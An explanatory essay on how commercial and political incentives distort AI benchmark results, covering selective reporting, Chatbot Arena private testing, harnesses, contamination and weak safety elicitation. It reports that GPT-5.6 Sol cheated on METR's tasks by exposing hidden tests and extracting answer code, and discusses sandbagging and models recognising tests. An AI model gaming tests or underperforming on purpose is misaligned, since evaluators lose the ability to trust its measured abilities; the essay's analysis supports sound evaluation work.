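# How incentives distort government and company benchmarking of AI models

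## The choices behind a benchmark score, and who makes them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A simple one might contain several hundred exam questions with known answers, and the score is the share that a model gets right. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, customers and investors read them, and governments have begun to base decisions on them.

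Most of those who test AI models have a stake in the results. A company wants the model it sells to look capable and safe. A government may want to restrict the same model, promote it against foreign rivals, or avoid a dispute with its developer. These interests can affect a result only through the decisions made in producing it, and there are more of those decisions than a reader would guess from a single published score.

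### What a test consists of

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, divides a benchmark into three parts. The dataset contains the inputs, usually paired with the desired answers. The task is the problem the dataset represents, such as summarising court judgments. The metric turns the model's outputs into a number.

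An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can or will do, and a benchmark is one kind of evaluation. Red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving, is an evaluation but not normally a benchmark, because the testers improvise.

A language model on its own only produces text, so testers run it inside software, called a harness, that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, more tools or more computing time. Poor elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Developers report their tests in a system card, a document released with the model. When developers run the tests themselves, the practice is called self-benchmarking.

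### Six choices

*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) identifies six discretionary choices in any benchmark: task, data, protocol, measurements, systems and transparency. The paper is about AI software for lawyers, and part of its criticism is that almost no public figures exist for such products. That criticism doesn't fit general-purpose models, whose developers regularly publish scores. The six choices still apply to those models because none of them depends on law, and several of the paper's examples come from medicine and ordinary chatbots.

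The tester first chooses which tasks will count as the ability being measured. A benchmark for legal software that covers only summarising does not measure drafting or checking whether a precedent still holds. A benchmark becomes misleading when its label is broader than its task. GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam made headlines, but Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that practising law is different from passing the exam.

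Then someone has to pick the questions. An academic study found that a research tool from Thomson Reuters, which the company had promoted as avoiding invented law and citations, "hallucinated" in 33% of test queries. The company replied with an internal error rate of 10%, which it had never published before. The two tests may have used different questions, but Guha and colleagues say nobody can tell without knowing how the company built its test. Another firm, Paxton AI, announced accuracy above 94% on what it called a Stanford hallucination benchmark. The questions asked whether one case explicitly overruled another, which is so easy to answer that a program that only counts words gets nearly all of them right.

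The testing protocol sets the prompt, the settings, the number of attempts, and whether the best, worst or average attempt counts. Google used a non-standard prompting technique when it tested its Gemini model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and reported that it outscored OpenAI's GPT-4. When testers later tested both models using the same procedure, GPT-4 scored higher.

The choice of measurement matters because an average can hide poor results in the cases that people care about most. Guha and colleagues cite a model that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 over all patients. It scored only 0.77 among patients without a chest drain, whose condition was still untreated and could kill them. Both scores are accurate, but a company selling the model would probably advertise the higher one.

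The tester also decides which systems and versions to compare. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, let a few favoured companies try out many private variants and show only the best. Even an honest tester who covers only the most popular products to save money denies small firms the chance to show that they do better.

The last choice is how transparent to be, and each option has a drawback. Open data lets outsiders find mistakes, but developers may then train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and scores start to reflect memorization. A held-out test prevents this by keeping the questions from developers, but outsiders can't check them either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested face recognition software since 1994, uses private data so that developers can't train on it.

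In older technical fields, a standards body would have settled many of these choices in advance. A standard in the strict sense is a procedure that experts agree on and a recognised organisation publishes. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations carry the authority of standards without having gone through that process, while the companies that sell AI are also leading designers of the tests. The same result can then be used for marketing, for governance and as evidence for or against regulation.

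### One model, three results

A single decision can greatly change a benchmark score, as a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, ran the model on a set of software tasks and tried to estimate its "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising the score through bugs in the test environment or strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model packed code into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to treat such runs, and calculated the result three ways.

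| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure seems fair because the model did not do the task, but it might have managed the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the run as a success treats skill at breaking the test as skill at programming, though finding a flaw in the test does take ability. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so although this rule sounds neutral, it produced an interval whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

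Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so a handful of runs can change the estimate a lot. METR says the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. To reach this conclusion on the highest-stakes question, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

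### Capability claims and safety claims

A capability claim is a statement that a model performs well at useful tasks, and a safety claim is a statement that it lacks a dangerous ability or has adequate safeguards. A company gains from high results on tests of useful abilities and from low results on tests of dangerous ones, but sometimes one test measures both. A software firm choosing a product would rather see a result of 270 hours than 11, while a reader worried about AI systems that automate AI research would rather see 11. A developer who could choose a different scoring rule for each audience could defend either number.

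Incentives can also affect elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. If a company spends weeks tuning prompts and tools for a coding benchmark but only an afternoon on a test of weapons knowledge, the coding score will be near the model's best, while the weapons score may be well below it. Nobody in the company has an obvious reason to object to the low weapons score.

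Eriksson and colleagues point to research on two related problems. "Sandbagging" is deliberate underperformance, and researchers have shown that developers can program a model to do it. "Safetywashing" is presenting an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety, which companies can do because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability.

These are perverse incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that push an evaluator away from reporting what is true and useful. They can distort a score without anyone lying. If each of the six choices has two defensible options that differ by two points on the final score, a tester who chooses by coin toss will, on average, land in the middle of the range. A tester who wants a high score and always picks the option that raises it will end up six points above that average, and can justify every choice. The tester may not even be aware of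 the bias, because people tend to look for errors in a result that disappoints them and to accept one that doesn't.

Selective reporting, or publishing only the favourable part of a larger set of results, adds to the effect. It also suggests that bias is more likely to enter when a company chooses which results to publish than when it runs internal tests. Guha and colleagues note that developers have strong reasons to keep internal tests accurate, since they need them to improve the product. A company that publishes flattering scores may therefore still know how well its model performs.

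### The evaluators

Guha and colleagues conclude that the institutions with money and access have conflicts of interest, while the independent ones lack money or expertise. This is a judgement about incentives rather than a measurement, and the public bodies they had in mind were mostly courts, bar associations and state agencies. The specialised government centres that test large AI models are a different case. Like everyone else who tests a model, though, they depend on someone for funding and access, and their reports may or may not lead to action.

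Developers pay for their own tests and need nobody's permission to run them. They publish the results in system cards and advertising, and use them in deciding whether to release a model. Most published safety claims begin with company testing, though government testers have also contributed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors that the companies select.

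The US government's main evaluator of AI models is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (earlier called the AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). It is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its federal allocation at $10 million a year and says it had stopped publishing its research. Developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, which all five major US developers had signed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and that the centre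 had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

The effect of the centre's findings is less clear. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that no one in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Such a body also risks capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it oversees, because a tester that needs the companies' goodwill for access has a reason to keep it. The opposite danger is overreach, in which a government evaluator tests, concludes or restricts more than its mandate or evidence supports.

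The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the American centre's counterpart, funded by the British government. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times that of the American centre, and the Associated Press at about eight times. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it too depends largely on developers' cooperation. Transformer reports that the institute's findings nevertheless inform regulation and the work of other agencies, and that recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities it found.

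In June 2026, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a testing role to the US National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency on the defence budget. The NSA director will use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not require developers to obtain a licence.

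The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and draws on its budget. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses, so access does not depend on goodwill alone. Benchmarks also help determine which models the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", a label that brings extra legal duties.

Third-party evaluators, which are neither the model's developer nor a government body, have the most varied circumstances. Academics depend heavily on grants, and journals reward creating a new benchmark more than rerunning an old one on this year's models. Commercial auditors may be paid by the company they examine. The signatories of a voluntary White House accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration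 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the published post. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. METR also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

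## How companies raise their published capability scores

A company can raise a model's published score without changing the model. It can choose which benchmark results to publish, test many versions and report the best one, pick a favourable prompt or harness, or pay for the benchmark itself. It can also train the model on material that resembles the test, but this may not make the model more useful.

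### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in 11 leading developers' announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63%) appeared only in a single developer's announcements, and 89 appeared for only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Someone comparing two companies' models will often find few scores in common.

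Companies also label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming ability, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence".

Companies also advertise results on tests they wrote. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own model, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. One legitimate reason to write new tests is that old ones become too easy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, say that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. But a company that writes its own test decides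 what to cover while knowing its model's strengths.

These figures show that announcements are a poor basis for comparison. They don't prove that companies hide bad results, because Baack and colleagues could count only what the companies published. Some of the variety is innocent, because programming tests, for example, don't apply to image generators. Proving selective reporting would require a list of every test each company ran. Researchers reconstructed part of such a list for one public ranking.

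### Testing many versions and publishing the best

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Users were puzzled because the model they had tried didn't seem that good. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a slightly different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". The ranking's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review and added the released version to the ranking.

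Some critics made a more serious accusation, which Meta denied, that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as an admission of manipulation. The admission is credible, given LeCun's senior position and how well his remark fits what had already come out about the Arena version. But it doesn't settle whether Meta trained on test questions, since using different models for different benchmarks is a separate practice.

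Meta had also tried many other versions before it released Llama 4. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unannounced models, they collected 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous entrants. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, and ten from Google over the whole period. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

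Several researchers who wrote the paper work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same ranking. They say they began investigating the ranking when one of Cohere's models seemed to reach users less often than its commercial rivals. Their jobs give them a motive to find unfairness, but most of the data they used is public, and the ranking's operators didn't dispute the count of Meta's versions.

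#### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. Each measured score contains random error, because a different group of users would have voted slightly differently. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about two-thirds of the measured scores will fall between 1,190 and 1,210.

If the company tests one version and publishes the result, the score will be right on average, but if it tests all 27 and publishes the highest, the score will average about 1,220. This is because the largest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about two standard deviations above the centre. The published score will almost always be too high, since the chance that all 27 scores are at or below the true value is one-half multiplied by itself 27 times, or about one in 134 million.

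| Equally good versions tested | Average excess if noise is 5 points | Average excess if noise is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

The first few extra versions bring most of the gain. The gain also depends on the noise in the scores, which halves when the number of votes quadruples. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of contests. Few users would notice such a small difference, but it can move a model several places up the ranking.

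Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site. They entered the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

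#### The operators' reply

Arena, the organisation that runs the ranking, correctly replied that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, since their scores had overlapping margins of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10, as in the example above. But a company can still use that noise to raise its published score by entering the same model twice and keeping the higher result.

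Arena and the researchers disagreed more sharply over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the original chart came from bell curves whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this width determined the result. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives the same figure for 50 versions if the noise is 5 points, so Arena's estimate matches what the best-of-many effect predicts for a well-tested model.

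The much larger gains in the simulation are plausible only if the versions really differ in how well they please voters. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that Arena's reply appears to refer to, argues that such gains are harmless because benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best models. This would be true if every company had the same chance to choose between versions and if pleasing Arena's voters were the same as being useful. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues show that a company with weaker models on average can outrank a better one if only the weaker company gets to test several versions. And the version that wins on Arena may be the one that writes the most agreeable answers, as the "conversational" Maverick suggests.

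The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena says it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and an older version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from when it was called LMArena, does describe anonymous testing before release. But after the criticism, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that companies may test several versions, so the earlier rules were probably less clear on that point. Arena also says that any company could do this if the site had capacity, and that in early 2025 it had tested two to three times as many unreleased models for Cohere as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. This counts against the idea that Arena simply favoured the largest companies, though some of Cohere's entries were part of the researchers' experiment.

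In its first response, Arena said that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, which stops companies from reporting the highest score they received. Willison pointed out that this misses the main objection, which is that a company can look at all its private scores before deciding which model to release, while the public never learns about the rest.

#### What changed afterwards

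LMArena's operators adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. They stated publicly in a September 2025 policy that all companies may test several versions before release. If a model collected its votes before release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The operators now keep a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 models to users while officially listing only 47 as retired.

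The new votes correct much of the error, because the company can't select them. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, the excess will fall to 5 or 6 points by 6,000 votes and to about 1 point by 30,000. But companies usually announce a new model before most of those votes are cast.

Arena's operators did not adopt the recommendation the researchers called crucial, to publish every private score permanently. Under the September 2025 policy, private results still go only to the company, which can withdraw a model during testing. The researchers also suggested allowing no more than three private versions at a time, but the policy sets no numerical limit. In its April 2026 rules, Arena kept the preliminary label and required a public promise that a model will be available within two weeks before its score can be listed early. The public can now see that a score is provisional, but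 not how many attempts preceded it.

### Choosing the prompt and the harness

Google's unusual prompting of Gemini on MMLU was an early example of a company raising a score through how it ran the test. Current models work through long tasks in many steps, and the harness, the software that runs the model, determines what information carries over from one step to the next. The harness can affect a score far more than the wording of a prompt can.

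ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by playing. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with humans. ARC Prize ran all models in the same plain harness to keep the comparison fair.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In July 2026 the company published an explanation, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and some short notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and, when space ran short, replaced the record with a summary (a technique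 called compaction). On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, and it probably wouldn't have searched so hard for faults in a harness that made its model look good. Its argument is still a good one, because it uses the two settings in its own products, and a test that switches them off understates what customers will get. A company can be biased in choosing which tests to examine and still be right about their faults. OpenAI's 2026 audits of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, raise the same difficulty, since its own models compete on both. In such cases it is best to check the specific fault the company alleges, and whether it has looked for similar faults in the tests where it does well.

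When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it in both kinds of harness on a set of games that is not fully public. ARC Prize published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

Both of Astra's scores are accurate. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The higher score is relevant to a programmer who plans to use OpenAI's features. The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With OpenAI's context management and the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, far above its best result in the standard harness.

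OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9% and described it as the most the test could measure. Many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admits that it made this mistake too. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

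The 99.9% figure is also a poor guide to how Astra compares with its rivals. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at first, then cleared every level when Nvidia built a special harness for it. If a good harness can bring two models to the top of a test, the test no longer shows which model is better. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with clear labels.

Scores can change even after publication. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while the mathematics test score of a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Some edits favoured competitors. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and an outside specialist said that figures routinely shift in the last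 hours before a launch. Both explanations are plausible, but such variation also lets a company choose among several figures on launch day.

### Training on material that resembles the test

Outsiders can often rerun a test in a different harness, but they can rarely see a company's training data, so they can't easily tell whether it included the test questions. Such contamination can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web.

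*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found overlaps of more than 45% between training text and some question-answering benchmarks. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time, well above chance. These findings concern older models and tests, and Wohnig and colleagues are promoting their own testing platform. The findings show that memorization is a real problem, but they don't show that any company caused it deliberately.

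In a milder form that breaks no rule, a company can train on questions similar to those in the test but leave out the test questions themselves. Branford and Kraft mention a common suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, but offer no direct evidence.

Singh and colleagues measured how much training on data from Chatbot Arena can raise a model's scores. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

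Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions and that a language model, rather than a human, judges the answers. Singh and colleagues chose it because models rank in nearly the same order on ArenaHard as on Arena itself. A model trained in this way still might not gain as much with human voters, so the size of the effect on the real ranking is unknown. The model would probably rise in the ranking, though, since training on the questions people ask on Arena should make it better at answering them.

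Some companies get much more Arena data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (those whose makers let anyone download them) together received about 30%. A company that tests more private versions gets more data as well as more scores to choose from. Arena's operators don't regard this as abuse, and their policy says that they share conversations with companies to help them improve their models. Held-out tests make it harder to train on the exact questions, but they don't stop a company from submitting many private versions.

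### Paying for the benchmark

Difficult benchmarks are expensive because experts have to write the questions. AI companies need new tests and can pay for them. In late 2024, OpenAI announced its model o3 and advertised its results on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the collection, but this became public only after the announcement. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep the arrangement quiet until o3's release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch conceded that it should have disclosed more, and said OpenAI's results could be checked on problems the company had not seen.

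Branford and Kraft present no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and someone had to pay the mathematicians, so their conclusion that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" goes too far. The secrecy is harder to defend. Readers who saw o3's score in December 2024 didn't know that OpenAI had funded the test, so they had no reason to ask what access it had. A verbal promise also gives outsiders nothing to check. OpenAI continued to use the benchmark in its marketing, and its launch post for Astra advertised a score of 98% on the hardest section.

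A funder can benefit from its influence over a test without seeing the questions, because how the makers select them can favour one model over another. In an example from Wohnig and colleagues, two models each solve half of a large set of tasks, but not the same half. If the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second doesn't, the first will look far superior. They say that a mild version of this occurred in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. Its makers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newer model, whether or not anyone intended it.

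### What keeps inflation in check

A company that exaggerates too much risks being found out by its customers. A large buyer can try several models on its own work before signing a contract, and will reject one that does badly there even if its benchmark score is high. Maverick's users noticed within days that its rank didn't match their experience. Small customers and casual users, whom advertising influences most, have less time to compare models and rely more on published scores, so they are the least likely to notice exaggeration.

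Independent testers provide some of the missing information. Their tests also involve choices, but the company selling the model doesn't make them. OpenAI presented record results when it launched Astra, but on the index that the firm Artificial Analysis then used, Astra got the same overall score as the model it replaced. According to TNW, the firm's tests showed real gains in some areas and losses in others. The next day, Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index with more private questions.

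Rivals also have a reason to look for inflated scores, which put them at a disadvantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is partly the work of a competitor, and the researchers' complaint about Arena led to better rules. However, a company has much less reason to expose a trick that it also uses. If every large developer publishes only its best benchmarks, none of them gains by drawing attention to the practice.

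A test's reputation seems to keep companies publishing their scores on it even after researchers report errors in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of the test in the 2025 company announcements studied by Baack and colleagues came after that report. This is partly because half the year was still to come, but there is no sign that the criticism put companies off.

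Reputation also restrains companies only when outsiders can discover the problem. Meta had released Maverick for anyone to download, so Arena's operators could run the public version through the same contests as the special one. Outsiders can't make that check on a company's private benchmark. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers looked in Astra's system card for an explanation of OpenAI's internal test of false statements and found that the card didn't even give the number of questions.

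## How companies omit or soften unfavourable safety findings

Unfavourable safety findings can be missed without anyone deciding to hide them, because a model can score low on a test of dangerous abilities simply because the company put little effort into the test. Raising a capability score takes more work, such as finding a better prompt or testing 27 versions of the model.

### Why dangerous-capability tests reward weak effort

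Developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable of serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an "inability safety case". Several large developers have built this argument into their safety policies. They test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it scores below a threshold, they can release it with ordinary safeguards; otherwise, the policy calls for stronger ones, which cost money, block some legitimate requests and may delay the launch.

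A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. A high score shows that the model has the ability, unless it cheated or had seen the answers in training. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case.

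Even the number of attempts allowed makes a large difference to the reported result. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Which figure is fairer depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can usually see at once which attempt worked, so ten attempts may be realistic. Someone following laboratory instructions can't easily check ten different versions, so a single attempt may be more realistic.

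*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples of how much elicitation can matter. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices.

| Test | Developer's result | Result with different elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| A set of hacking tests, run by Meta | 5% | 100%, by other researchers |
| An AI research test, run by Google DeepMind | about 0.15 | about 0.72, by DeepMind, allowing several attempts |
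| AI research tasks, run by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51, by METR |

Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is. Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and DeepMind corrected its own figure. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities even with better elicitation, so Meta's conclusion was right, although its tests couldn't support it.

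Haste or inexperience could explain all three cases, but incentives affect which mistakes get corrected. Companies tend to fix mistakes that lower a capability score. OpenAI, for example, looked for faults in the harness when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. A company has no commercial reason to question a low score on a weapons test, so mistakes that make a model look less dangerous can remain until release.

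*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) compares AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran. A developer could train a model to do something similar, and some models can already recognise tests without being taught to. Investigators could find Volkswagen's software, but weak elicitation leaves no such evidence because the fault lies in work that the testers didn't do.

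### Tests that companies skip or report late

A company can avoid a bad result by not running the test. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company skipped a test or withheld the result, because it publishes the same thing in either case. An index of AI agents (products that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) found only four with their own system card. Leon Staufer, the index's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers report on the safety of the underlying language model but disclose little about the agent they built on it. The agent's tools and memory can create dangers that the model doesn't have by itself.

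A missing test can also postpone a safeguard. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" for hacking ability. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thinks this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. If OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguards depend on a test that nobody has developed, and OpenAI has little reason to develop one quickly.

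Gallagher also describes a case in which Google seems to have published the safety report after releasing the product. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its policy to run new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because the update ran on the older model, and later added that further tests by Google had confirmed it was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing and the jump in the score make this plausible but don't prove it.

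### When silence counts as bad news

According to a well-known argument in economics, companies shouldn't be able to gain by keeping quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose five companies have tested their products for safety and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers know the five scores but not which company got which, and they pay more for a product they expect to be safer. Companies may stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check any published score.

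If no company publishes its score, buyers expect every product to be average, with a score of 60. This underrates the companies that scored 80 and 100, so they publish. The average among the remaining companies then falls, which gives the next-highest scorer a reason to publish.

| Scores of the silent companies | What buyers expect of a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
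| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody |

Every company except the worst ends up publishing, and buyers can work out the worst one's score from its silence.

The argument fails if buyers can't tell whether a silent company has run the test. If there are also five untested companies whose products would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the tested companies with 60, 80 and 100 still publish, but those with 20 and 40 can stay silent and be mistaken for untested ones. The seven silent companies' products average about 51, so neither of the two would gain by publishing. Buyers treat the worst company as if it had scored 51 instead of 20. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, analysed this problem in 1985.

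In this example, the untested companies would benefit from running the test in secret, since they could publish a good result and hide a bad one. An AI company's safety policy can reverse that incentive. If the company has promised to hold back any model that fails, discovering a failure hurts the company even if no outsider hears of it, so it may prefer not to run the test.

The market for AI models also departs from the theory in other ways. Outsiders can rarely check a company's safety tests. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of evaluation reports, found that most omitted the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Buyers may also not care enough to punish a company for withholding results. A firm that wants a programming assistant loses nothing directly if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, because the harm would fall on other people. And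 when most companies leave out the same information, buyers can infer little about any one company from the omission.

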